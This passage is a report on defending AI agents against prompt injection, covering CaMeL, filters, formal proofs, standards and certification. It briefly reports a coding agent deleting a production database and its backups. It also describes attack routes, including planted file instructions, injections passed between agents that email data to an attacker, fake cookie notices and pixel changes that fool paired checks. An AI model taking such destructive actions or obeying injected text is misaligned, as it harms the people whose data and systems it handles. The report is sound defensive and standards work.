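The guarantee is that only tool calls in a plan made from trusted instructions can run, and that the policies apply to every call. Untrusted data can still affect which of the plan's existing branches the interpreter follows. The privileged model may write a different program on each run, but the interpreter enforces the same rules on all of them. The guarantee assumes that the user's request is honest, the interpreter is correct and the policies express what the company wants. It doesn't ensure that the program does the task well or that a summary is accurate.

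### Task success and cost

An agent protected by CaMeL completes fewer tasks. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared defences on the AgentDojo tasks using GPT-4o. An undefended agent completed 83.0% of ordinary tasks, while CaMeL's published result was 53.6%, with no successful attacks. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens. At the small-model prices assumed for the test campaign, this would raise the cost of one mail assistant run from 0.8 cents to about 2.2 cents.

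CaMeL's policies still reduce task completion with newer models. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, ran CaMeL with GPT-5.2 on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, three times each. It completed 32 of 48 runs with its policies off and 18 of 48 with them on. Because there were only 16 different tasks, the 95% interval for the completion rate with policies on runs from about 11% to 64%. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a rival design, reports that its adaptation of CaMeL's released code completed 29 of AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for its own system.

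None of the 629 attacks in that test of CaMeL succeeded. By the rule of three, this result could at best support a claim that fewer than 0.5% of similar attacks would work. Any argument for a lower rate depends on CaMeL's design, so gaps in the design matter more than another benchmark with no successful attacks.

### Gaps in CaMeL's protection

Some of the gaps are ordinary software faults. Garby and colleagues found that when a CaMeL program inserts an untrusted value into text, the interpreter treats the result as trusted. They also describe a subtler leak. Roughly, a program starts with two public flags, A and B, both set to true. If a secret bank balance is high, the program sets A to false, and the interpreter marks A as secret. The program then sets B to false only if A is still true. When the balance is high, that step never runs, so B stays true and public, and a later step can send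 an email that depends on B. An outside attacker doesn't write the program, so he would need the privileged model to produce code like this. These faults can be fixed permanently, unlike a model's 2% tendency to obey injected instructions.

Garby and colleagues also saw an attack succeed without any fault in the interpreter. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, the privileged model wrote a program that included every tool and used the file's contents to select among them. Whoever controlled the file could choose the agent's actions, even though the plan never changed. No attack in their tests succeeded with the policies on.

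Another gap appears when agents give each other work. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL without policies. A user asked the system to send Julie a summary of job applicants on Slack. One agent fetched the data, which contained a planted instruction, and a coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the agent that sends messages. That agent's privileged model treated the whole request as trusted, so it also emailed the data to the attacker.

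The repair preserves the labels by sending instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On a benchmark of multi-agent tasks, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and 0.0% with the repair. The 0.2% rate understates the risk from an attack designed to exploit the gap.

CaMeL is hardest to apply to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The command "click at this position" can log a user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed, so a policy can't distinguish dangerous clicks from safe ones. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) had the privileged model plan for many possible screens in advance. The plans averaged 41 tool calls, compared with about five in AgentDojo, and the system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a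 fake cookie notice to steer the agent down a branch already in the plan, for example to a malicious website.

### Why stacked filters give a weaker guarantee

Many companies add filters that estimate whether a text is malicious. Suppose a filter on incoming mail misses 2% of injections and a filter on the assistant's actions misses 5%. If the misses are independent, both filters miss 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1% of injections. But if the action filter misses every injection that the mail filter misses, 2% get past both, the same as with the mail filter alone.

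For miss rates p and q with a correlation of r between the misses, the joint rate is

pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

With a correlation of r = 0.1, the example gives 0.41%, four times the figure for independent filters, and with r at about 0.62 it gives the full 2%. Correlation is likely if the suppliers trained both filters on the same published attacks, or if neither filter can read an unusual encoding. Attackers will also look for messages that pass both filters.

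The tester can measure the joint rate by sending the same attacks through both filters. She would need about 3,000 independent attacks, all blocked, to claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% for attacks of that kind.

Foerster and colleagues give an example of checks that fail together. One of their safeguards compared the screen-reading model's answer with the web page's underlying code, and another asked a second model to confirm the answer. An attacker who changed the pixels of an advertisement could make the screen-reading model give an answer that looked consistent with the screenshot, the code and the original instruction.

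Filters can still do very well in tests. Bhagwatkar and colleagues used a language model to remove suspicious instructions from everything an agent's tools returned. On AgentDojo, this filter also reduced successful attacks to zero, and the agent completed 74.1% of ordinary tasks, far more than with CaMeL. However, the researchers concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak and called for stronger, adaptive ones. The filter was tested on only one set of attacks, and differently worded ones could get through. CaMeL's result is also supported by an argument that doesn't depend on how an attack is worded.

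Combining a filter with the address rule avoids the problem of dependence, because two checks can't both fail more often than the more reliable one fails alone. If the address rule never lets mail reach an unlisted recipient, the rate at which both checks fail to stop that harm is zero, whatever the correlation between them.

### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification proves mathematically that a system has a stated property for every input the proof covers, not just the inputs someone tested. Part 3 of the 42119 series, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), gives guidance on formal verification, simulation and evaluation as complements to testing. In October 2025, ISO listed the final draft as unpublished and referred back to its committee.

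The draft specification describes properties that a neural network should have. For example, a classifier that recognises a dog in a picture should also recognise it in any slightly lighter or darker version. Abstract interpretation can check such properties by tracking ranges instead of exact numbers. Suppose an input lies between 0 and 1, and a network copies it into two neurons and subtracts one from the other. The true output is always 0, but the method tracks only the range of each neuron, so it calculates that the output lies between −1 and 1. The method never confirms a false property, but here it fails to confirm a true one, that the output stays below 0.5.

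Solver-based methods are more precise but can handle only smaller networks. They express the network and the property as mathematical constraints and search for a counterexample. According to the draft, verifying deep networks is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and even basic properties are hard to verify.

A proof that the mail assistant's model resists injections is much further away. The model has billions of parameters, and nobody has a mathematical definition that separates malicious messages from legitimate requests. Random sampling is a more basic problem, because softmax gives every token a probability above zero at any temperature above 0. The model can therefore start a "forward" command unless the serving software discards the token that begins it, and otherwise the most anyone could prove is an upper limit on the probability that it does.

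Proving security properties is more realistic for the software around the model than for the model itself. Garby and colleagues created LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, as in CaMeL. They proved a property called noninterference, which means that changing a secret input can't change the probabilities of any output that isn't allowed to depend on it, although it may affect whether the program finishes. The same guarantee applies to untrusted inputs, except where a program explicitly marks a value as trusted. A computer has checked the proof, which covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run.

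The agent completed 36 of 48 banking runs with GPT-5.2. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks succeeded, both on the same task. The user had asked the agent to pay a bill as described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent's program had marked the file as trusted because the task required it, but no label can show whether a payment request in a file is the one the user expected.

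A proof can also cover a single plan. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) translates a CaMeL program into a finite set of states and the possible steps between them. A program called a model checker then searches every path before any tool runs. For the mail assistant, it could confirm that an approval step comes before every step that sends an invoice. If it finds a path without approval, the privileged model receives a description of that path and can repair the plan. The method simplifies loops, so it may reject some safe plans.

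All these proofs verify a system or plan against its specification, and the company still has to validate the specification itself.

### Containment and its price

At BSides Las Vegas on 3 August 2026, Emily Choi-Greene, chief executive of the security company ClearlyAI, told companies to "assume that the model will eventually be manipulated" and to design their systems to contain the failure (SC World, 2026). She considers perfect obedience the wrong goal and recommends giving each model a narrow task with few tools. No single model should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally.

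This advice holds whether or not Vassilev is right that some prompt will get past any set of guardrails. Following it also limits the damage when a test or a filter misses something. But Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that when work is split among models, an attack can pass from one to the next unless the data keeps its labels.

The usual objection is that tight limits remove much of what makes an agent useful. With the address rule in place, for example, the mail assistant can't answer a new customer until someone adds the customer to the list. Some designers accept this openly. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers who designed their patterns to prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

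Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Secure AI Agents* that benchmarks understate how many useful tasks are lost when agents must follow a fixed plan. Such a plan can break when a program is missing or a service has changed, and an agent fixing a software fault can't know in advance which files it will need. Yet only six of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark require a change of plan or policy. They would let agents revise their plans and have a language model judge some of the changes, provided that model sees only narrow, structured information. This would recover some useful tasks, but testers would have to measure the judging model's error rate.

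A user's intent is also hard to express as a rule. Xiang and colleagues give the example of a request to summarise "urgent" emails, since users differ on what counts as urgent. At the Black Hat conference, Ben Hanson of the security company Zenity described a related case in which the coding tool Cursor, running on Claude, deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The system had checked that the agent was allowed to delete data, but not whether anyone wanted this data deleted. Narrower permissions might have prevented that loss, but they can't determine whether an allowed action fits the task.

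A rule can match the user's intent more closely if it depends on their request. In *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), before the agent opens any untrusted text, a language model reads the request and chooses which sources may supply each sensitive value. For a payment, the recipient might have to appear in the request itself, in a message from an authenticated sender whom the user named, or in the user's protected records. Conventional code then checks every action that changes something. On the AgentDyn benchmark with GPT-4o-mini, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 49.6% to 0.3%, while the share of ordinary tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 36.7%.

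Ma and colleagues proved that a value found only in text an attacker can write never reaches a parameter protected by such a source rule. The remaining 0.3% must therefore fall outside the proof or break one of its assumptions. The proof also doesn't cover misleading replies to the user or stolen accounts. If the user tells the assistant to pay whatever Alice's email asks for, a request from a thief who controls Alice's mailbox will pass the check.

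## What standards, laws and certificates can require

A customer who buys the mail assistant usually can't repeat the supplier's tests or inspect the rules on its mail server. She relies on standards and laws that set requirements for suppliers, and on certificates stating that suppliers met them. How much she can learn from these about the risk of an attack depends on the kind of requirement.

### Process, control or result

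A standard can require the developer to follow a process, the system to contain a control, or a test to produce a certain result.

| Requirement | Example for the mail assistant | How an assessor checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Process | The supplier tests for prompt injection before each release | Reads the test plans and reports |
| Control | The mail server delivers only to approved addresses | Inspects the rule and submits forbidden messages |
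| Result | An attacker with ten attempts succeeds less than 1% of the time | Runs the attacks and counts |

Processes and controls are easy to check even when the model's output varies. A test report reads the same every time, and a correct address rule always blocks the same message. Results are harder to check because two competent laboratories can test the same assistant and disagree by chance. For example, if a standard requires 59 runs without a failure, an assistant that fails in 1% of runs passes 55% of the time, so two laboratories would reach opposite verdicts almost half the time.

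A committee that wants to require a test result also has to set a maximum rate of successful attacks for products it has never seen. A rate that is harmless for an assistant that summarises newsletters could be ruinous for one that pays bills. The committee then has to choose the attacks used in the test. Suppliers will train their models to resist published attacks and little else, but if the attacks are kept secret, suppliers can't tell in advance whether they comply.

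These are good reasons to require processes and controls instead, as most current documents do. But a supplier can follow every step of a testing process and still sell an assistant that obeys one injection in ten. Required controls protect the customer better, but only where conventional code can block the harm.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act's main technical requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include AI used in recruitment, education and law enforcement. An assistant that screens job applications would be high-risk, but an ordinary mail assistant isn't.

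Article 15 requires such a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform "consistently" in these respects throughout its life. It doesn't define consistency for a system whose output varies. The sensible reading is that the failure rate has to stay acceptably low, since an assistant that follows every injected instruction is also consistent. The article also requires resilience against outsiders who try to alter the system's use, outputs or performance.

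Two other articles come closer to requiring a measured result. Article 9 requires suppliers to test against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" they define beforehand, so a test result may be a rate. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to state the level of cybersecurity for which the supplier tested the system. Neither article sets the threshold or the number of runs.

The draft European standard on risk management, prEN 18228, also leaves the threshold to the supplier. It requires suppliers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but doesn't specify acceptable levels, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*. One supplier could set its threshold at 0.1% and another at 5%, and both could follow the standard.

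None of these duties applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but an amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed them, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. A system already in service on those dates falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. That gives suppliers of older systems a reason to avoid redesigns, including ones that would improve safety.

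Late standards were one reason for the delay. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The standards matter because once the EU's Official Journal lists one as harmonised, the law presumes that a supplier who follows it meets the corresponding requirement.

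Only one standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, had been listed by October 2026. The Commission announced the listing on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports. EN 18286 covers quality management processes, and the law firm Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) notes that its presumption of conformity applies to Article 17, the Act's article on quality management. So a supplier who follows the standard gets no presumption that its product resists attack.

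### The draft cybersecurity standard

The draft standard prEN 18282, from May 2026, is meant to support the cybersecurity part of Article 15. It covers poisoned training data, poisoned models, adversarial inputs, theft of confidential information and flaws in the model. For each, it has sections on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling an attack.

The draft is more useful for testing language models than the 2020 technical report TR 29119-11. It still defines an adversarial example as an input with a small alteration, but it defines direct and indirect prompt injection separately. It defines a configuration as the parameters, system prompts, execution settings and integration settings that influence the model's behaviour. A certificate could use that definition, but the supplier would need to add the serving software and the model's exact version.

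A clause on testing has headings for red teaming, acceptance criteria, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the events in a system's life that trigger a test. No heading mentions repeated attempts or the number of runs. The section on acceptance criteria is less than a page long, so it has little room for statistics.

According to the introduction, nobody can eliminate all cybersecurity risk, and the standard doesn't guarantee protection against every attack. This is realistic, but it makes the acceptable failure rate more important. The draft defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, so a supplier needs some estimate of how often attacks succeed to apply the definition properly. Suppliers may also replace a technique that isn't reasonably attainable with another measure if they justify it in their documentation. An assessor would then have to decide whether the alternative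 works, and the best evidence would be a measured rate of successful attacks.

prEN 18282 was still a draft in December 2026. National bodies sought comments on it over the summer, and the German body, DIN, accepted them until 15 July. A catalogue entry from June gives a publication date of 12 January 2027, but such dates are unreliable. The same catalogue once gave 31 January 2027 for EN 18286, which had already appeared by July 2026, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg. After publication, prEN 18282 would still have to be listed in the Official Journal before it gave suppliers the legal benefit.

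CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional measure for AI standards under which a draft that gets a positive response at the comment stage can skip the final vote. The committee then deals with the comments in the next version. If this happens with prEN 18282, a request to add a minimum number of repeated runs would have to wait for that version.

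Outsiders also have trouble following the work. DIN charges at least €149.80 for the draft. On 27 November, the European Ombudsman announced that it had asked the Commission for more openness in how these standards are made (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### ETSI EN 304 223

ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, adopted *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223) as a European standard on 8 December 2025. National bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting national standards. The standard covers generative AI and applies whether or not a system is high-risk, but it isn't a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

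In standards of this kind, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The difference matters most for repeated testing and updates:

| Subject | Required | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Developers test what they release, and operators test before deployment | Both use independent security testers |
| Models made by others | Developers and operators rerun evaluations on models they intend to use | |
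| Model updates | Operators tell users before an update | Developers treat a major update as a new version and test it again |
| Settings | Developers and operators assess the risks of new or changed options | Developers log changes to system prompts and other settings |
| Use | Operators log system and user actions | Developers and operators watch for sudden or gradual changes in behaviour |

The standard requires developers to rerun an evaluation but sets no number of runs and no maximum failure rate, so a single rerun meets the requirement. It only recommends testing after a major update and doesn't define "major", and few people would call adding one sentence to the system prompt a major update.

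One requirement in the ETSI standard appears to specify a result. Developers and operators must ensure that systems "are designed and implemented to withstand adversarial AI attacks". Because the requirement sets no acceptable failure rate, it could exclude an assistant that obeys one prompt injection in 10,000 or admit any product with some sort of defence, depending on how strictly it is read. With no rate to check, an assessor will probably look at the design documents and test reports, which turns the requirement into one about process. ETSI's companion document, TS 104 216, covers how to assess conformity with the standard.

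An assessor can check some of ETSI's requirements without statistics. An AI system may have only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function, and a developer who offers outside access to a model must apply controls against attacks through that access, such as a limit on the number of requests. Restricting permissions reduces the damage from an attack, and limiting requests reduces the number of attempts.

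### NIST's overlays and its work on agents

NIST's catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, is the basis for the security of US federal computer systems. An overlay is a selection from the catalogue, adapted to one kind of system. In an August 2025 concept paper, NIST proposed a series called *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems*. It planned separate overlays for generative assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents and AI developers.

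Overlays mostly specify controls, but the catalogue also covers testing and change, and some of its entries contain blanks. One requires penetration tests at a frequency that each organisation fills in. Another requires organisations to analyse how a change would affect security before making it. An overlay for agents could set the test frequency to "before every model update", which would improve on an annual test. But the penetration testing entry has no blank for the number of runs or the highest acceptable success rate, so NIST would have to write that requirement itself.

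CAISI began its work on agents in January 2026 by asking the public for information about threats, defences and ways to measure security. NIST announced an AI Agent Standards Initiative the following month. The request, the initiative and the draft NIST AI 800-2 place no requirements on suppliers.

### A specimen certificate

None of these texts would give the mail assistant's customer a measured rate. The invented specimen below contains what a certificate would need, and it lists the control separately from the measured result. The control is the address rule, which keeps mail from reaching strangers. The result therefore covers a harm that the rule can't prevent, a summary that tells staff to pay money into a criminal's bank account.

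| Clause | Wording |
|---|---|
| Configuration | Mail assistant, build 214, with the model version, settings, system prompt, tools, permissions, filters and serving software listed in Annex A. New random seed for every run |
| Control | The mail server delivers the assistant's messages only to addresses on the approved list |
| Attack set | Hidden instructions in incoming mail, written by attacking program 3.2. The supplier had not seen the messages |
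| Attempts allowed | Ten messages per attacker, who never sees the summaries |
| Failure | The summary presents the attacker's account number, in any form, as the account to pay. Software searches for the number, and a person reads every summary |
| Maximum rate | Fewer than 1% of attackers succeed within ten attempts |
| Confidence level | 95%, from 299 independently started attackers and no failures |
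| Other tests | None started on this build |
| Expiry | 11 March 2027, three months after the test, or earlier after a change that Annex B doesn't allow |

The laboratory counts attackers instead of messages, because one attacker's ten messages may resemble each other closely. The test takes 2,990 runs. At the prices assumed for the automated campaign, those runs cost about $30 with the small model or $300 with the large one, before paying for the attacking program and the reader. (A person who spends 30 seconds on each summary needs about 25 hours, so the reading is the main expense.)

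The certified 1% limit on attack success applies only to attackers who get ten attempts. If every attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, an assistant at that 1% limit would let an attacker with 100 attempts succeed almost 10% of the time. The company therefore has to enforce the ten-attempt limit, for example by blocking a sender after ten suspicious messages, and list that rule in Annex A. It also can't apply the 1% figure to attacks by human experts, because the laboratory tested only one attacking program.

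Each kind of variation threatens a different part of the certificate:

| What varies | Clause at risk | What reduces the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw of tokens | Maximum rate and confidence level | A new seed for each run and a number of runs fixed in advance |
| Server load and rounding | Configuration | Testing on the serving software that customers use |
| The provider's model | Configuration | A dated version, and regular comparison of outputs |
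| Mail, documents and the date | Configuration and attack set | Test data that resembles the customer's |
| Verdicts on the summaries | Failure | An exact search and a human reader |
| The attacker's persistence | Attempts allowed | Enforced limits on senders |
| New attack techniques | Attack set | An early expiry date and fresh attacks |

The three-month expiry date is a judgment and can't be calculated from the test statistics. The 95% confidence applies to the tested attacks for as long as the configuration stays the same, but attackers improve in the meantime, as CAISI's new attacks on an unchanged agent showed. A supplier whose product handles payments might need a shorter period. The AI Act lets certificates run for up to four years for the listed uses and five for regulated products. That may suit a certificate for a company's procedures, but it is far too long for a measured attack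 success rate.

### When a change voids the certificate

The simplest rule is that any change voids the certificate. This is safe in theory, but a provider of hosted models may change its serving software every week, and a supplier might delay an urgent security patch to keep its certificate.

A rule based on the size of the change, such as ETSI's recommendation for major updates, also fails, because a small edit to the system prompt can change the failure rate and a completely new model leaves the address rule as strong as before.

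The AI Act instead bases reassessment on a change's effects. A supplier needs a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", a change that was not planned for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose. This is the right principle, but it is hard to apply to a failure rate. Only a new test can establish whether the rate has changed, so the supplier has to decide whether to test without that evidence.

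Separating controls from measured results solves part of the problem:

| Change | Certified address rule | Certified failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| New sentence in the system prompt | Still valid | Retest |
| New model version | Still valid | Retest |
| Different GPU type | Still valid | Short check |
| New mail server software | Rerun the script of forbidden messages | Still valid |
| New tool that posts to websites | No longer keeps invoices inside the company | Retest |

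In the last row, the mail server still enforces its rule, but the assistant now has another way to send data out. An assessor therefore has to consider what the rule protects, even when the rule hasn't changed.

### Approving changes in advance

Makers of medical devices had the same problem with software that improves after approval. Normally a significant change to a device requires a new application to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Since December 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without applying again.

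According to the FDA's final guidance for AI-enabled devices, issued in December 2024, a plan has three parts. The first is a description of the intended changes. The second is a protocol for collecting data, retraining the model, testing it and releasing the update, including the results a new version must achieve. The third is an impact assessment, which covers the benefits and risks of the changes. For example, a company whose software looks for tumours could plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. If a retrained version misses too many tumours in the test, the company can't release it under the plan.

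Annex B of the specimen certificate could work the same way:

- Allowed changes: edits to the system prompt, updates from the same model provider, and new languages for summaries.
- Changes that need a new certificate: new tools, wider permissions, and removal of a filter or limit.
- Protocol: 299 new attackers and no failures, plus a test that the assistant still completes its ordinary work.
- Impact: how each change could weaken the defences, and how the supplier would return to the previous version.

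Similarly, under the AI Act, when a system continues to learn after release, changes that the supplier determined and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

The most valuable part of the FDA's approach is that a supplier commits to a test and a limit in advance, so it can't choose an easier test after seeing a bad result. That part transfers well to security, but several others need changes.

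A manufacturer of tumour-detection software can use similar patients for each test because tumours don't adapt to the software. Attackers do adapt, so a supplier who reuses the same attacks will end up certifying resistance to last year's methods. The plan has to state who writes new attacks and how much effort they spend.

A device manufacturer also decides when its software changes, whereas the supplier of the mail assistant can follow the plan only if the model provider keeps the old version available until the tests are finished. ETSI recommends that developers offer versioned access and previews for this purpose, but doesn't require them to.

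Security patches are often too urgent to wait for a full test. The plan could let the supplier release an emergency patch immediately, suspend the certified failure rate, and give the laboratory two weeks to retest. The certified address rule would stay in force meanwhile.

Finally, a plan should compare each version with the original limit, not with the version before it. If the plan allows each update to be half a percentage point worse than the last, an assistant that starts at 1% could reach 6% after ten updates and still comply. Each new version also gives the supplier another chance to pass by luck, so the certificate should list the failed versions too.

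### Who would check

Independent audits of AI already exist, but they mainly cover processes. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 42006 does the same for the bodies that audit and certify such systems. Portail Qualité lists both as published, but in July 2026 it still listed prEN 18285, a European framework for assessing the conformity of AI, as under development. Under the AI Act, suppliers assess most of the listed high-risk uses themselves, so a customer can't assume that an outsider has tested the product.

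In the United States, recent efforts focus on auditors. The audit duty in Illinois SB 315 requires an auditor to examine a developer's evidence but does not prescribe a test. California's AB 1405 concerns a registry of AI auditors. A registry can help a customer find out who carried out an audit, but two registered auditors may still use different attacks and numbers of runs.

Six technology companies and President Trump signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. The Associated Press article *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* describes commitments on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These concern how a company supervises itself, and none specifies a test method or a maximum failure rate.

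When no test method is required, an auditor's choice of test can decide the outcome. Suppose 2% of attackers succeed against the mail assistant, twice the specimen's limit. If one auditor requires the assistant to withstand 20 attackers in a row, it passes 67% of the time. If another requires 299, it passes about once in 400 audits. Both auditors may be honest and competent, but a supplier who chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to prefer the first.

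A law could reduce this problem without setting a failure rate for every product. It could require each audit report to publish the configuration, the source of the attacks, the number of attempts, every failure and every test the auditor started. A customer could then calculate the confidence bound herself.

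## Industry proposals for common AI security standards

An auditor who tests the mail assistant has to choose from many sets of definitions and lists of threats. The SANS Institute (2026), which trains security staff, complained in April that a practitioner can open ten documents from ten respected bodies and find ten definitions of "AI risk". Its chief of research, Rob T. Lee, said that students who ask which framework to follow get different answers.

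The institute also blames these conflicts for real incidents, but its evidence is weak because it concerns skills gaps, which could exist even if all the documents were consistent. In the survey it cites, 60% of organisations said their teams lack the skills to defend against current threats, and 27% reported breaches linked to those gaps.

The differences in wording affect which risks are covered, even within one organisation. *AI Security Overview*, from the software security non-profit OWASP's AI Exchange project, defines security as preventing unauthorised access, use, disclosure, disruption, modification or destruction. OWASP designed a separate verification standard to reduce security, privacy and safety risks. If the mail assistant gave an employee dangerous medical advice without being attacked, that wouldn't be a security failure under the AI Exchange's definition, but it could fall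 within the verification standard's scope.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project's *GenAI Security Industry Framework Crosswalk* (2026) links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to controls in 25 frameworks.

Shared terminology alone would not make two products comparable. Promptfoo's *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers* identifies the number of attempts, the prompts and the judge as choices that change a reported rate. Suppose two suppliers truthfully claim to have tested for prompt injection under the same standard, and both report that 2% of injections succeeded. One sent each injection once, and the other sent each up to ten times. If every try had the same chance of success, the second supplier's product fails on about 0.2% of tries, compared with 2% for the first.

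### MOSAIC

On 21 April 2026, several of the bodies that write this guidance met at the AI Security Policy Forum, held beside the SANS AI Cybersecurity Summit, and formed MOSAIC (Multi-Organization Secure AI Coordination). The Center for Internet Security's *MOSAIC Coalition Launches to Operationalize AI Security Standards and Reduce Industry Fragmentation* (2026) lists eight charter members: the center, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance, the SANS Institute, the Coalition for Secure AI, the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, and two OWASP projects.

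The founders chose not to write an eleventh framework because it could easily have added another definition. Rob van der Veer, who founded the AI Exchange and co-edits the security standard for the EU AI Act, said their job was to connect the existing frameworks. They planned to agree first on what "safety", "security" and "risk" mean.

The main tool in these proposals is a shared taxonomy, which the AI Exchange built on an open-source platform called OpenCRE. It links terms, controls and concepts across standards, so a reader can go from a clause in one document to related clauses in others. Linked clauses can still set different requirements. ETSI's standard recommends a new test after a major update, while a draft of OWASP's verification standard requires tests after every model update. A taxonomy can put both under "testing after changes", but a supplier who follows ETSI's recommendation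 may still fail OWASP's requirement.

By June, a beta version of the taxonomy was online and MOSAIC had a website, but its code repository, OWASP's *MOSAIC*, listed no releases. MOSAIC's *News & announcements* describes plans for a standardised map of the members' work and for alignment with SC 42, the ISO/IEC committee on AI.

In *MOSAIC is coming to OWASP*, a May message to OWASP's board, van der Veer (2026) wrote that MOSAIC would at worst be a map of initiatives with a few issues to settle, such as terminology. At best, many organisations would use it to speak with "one voice". He also urged the board to approve the repository quickly, before another member could set up a rival one.

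The members remain independent and have kept publishing. In September, the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) introduced an Agent Control Standard. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Mission and Scope* includes its own risk and controls taxonomy, with a checklist and a scorecard. The agreement allows this because it covers only coordination, but the shared taxonomy now has more documents to link.

### The Open Secure AI Alliance and SAFE

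The Open Secure AI Alliance began on 27 July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had attacked Hugging Face. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that membership grew from about two dozen organisations to more than 120 in about a week. On 4 August, as the Black Hat conference opened, the alliance proposed its Shared AI Findings Exchange, or SAFE.

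SAFE is mainly a plan for sharing information about incidents, although news reports call it a set of guidelines. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) compares it to NASA's confidential system for reporting aviation safety problems. A company would report an attack or a near miss in confidence. The group would then notify anyone affected, look for controls that fail repeatedly, and publish recommendations. Contributors from Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, NVIDIA and Red Hat wrote the draft, which was open for public comment.

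Such reports could help testers choose better attacks. If five companies report that a forged note from a finance director fooled their assistants, every tester should try one. The reports can't show how often attacks succeed, though, because they leave out failed attempts. Forty leaked invoices could come from 400 hostile messages or from four million. Some members, such as Uber, which monitors more than 200,000 agent sessions a day, could supply the number of attempts. Even then, the rate would include only the successful attacks that somebody noticed.

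The exchange also depends on who takes part. When the alliance published the proposal, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not joined, although OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed serious incidents.

Members have also contributed software, including Microsoft's PyRIT and NVIDIA's Garak, which testers already use. Sharing a tool makes a test easier to repeat, but testers can still use different settings. Frank Dickson, an analyst at the research company IDC, questioned how anyone would validate software that volunteers contribute and manage in the open. The draft suggests that SAFE might later publish reusable tests.

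### OWASP's verification standard

OWASP's *Artificial Intelligence Security Verification Standard (AISVS)* gives more technical detail. Version 1.0 has 191 requirements in 12 chapters, on subjects from training data to monitoring. Each requirement has one of three levels. Level 1 applies to every AI system, level 2 to systems that handle sensitive data or make consequential decisions, and level 3 to targets such as critical infrastructure. OWASP recommends at least level 2 for most systems in production, which would include the mail assistant.

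In the talk *OWASP AISVS*, Komenda (2026), one of the project's leaders, contrasts the standard with older security methods that assume deterministic behaviour. He says testers can evaluate its requirements consistently.

Many of the requirements can be checked in ways that don't depend on the model's output. For example, under requirement C9.4.3, the tester verifies "that agent identity credentials rotate on a defined schedule" by comparing the schedule with the log. A second tester who does the same will reach the same verdict.

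Other requirements call for controls that work only part of the time. *OWASP AISVS 1.0*, by Beard of the assurance company LRQA, lists several controls for the Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting agents to tools. One is a list of approved servers, which a tester can check by trying to connect to servers that aren't on it. Another is screening what the tools return for hidden instructions. A tester can confirm that the screen is running, but if it misses 5% of injections, she has to decide whether that meets the requirement. Beard concludes that AI security is becoming measurable. For screening, that would take an agreed way to measure how well the screen works, as well as a requirement to have a screen.

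### MLCommons and standards written as code

MLCommons, an industry consortium with more than 125 members, proposes to turn standards into automated tests. Bodies such as ISO would continue to set written objectives, which MLCommons would express as benchmarks, programs that send a set of prompts, evaluate the answers and compute a score. MLCommons already publishes the AILuminate benchmarks for safety and security and contributes to the ISO/IEC 42119 series on testing AI.

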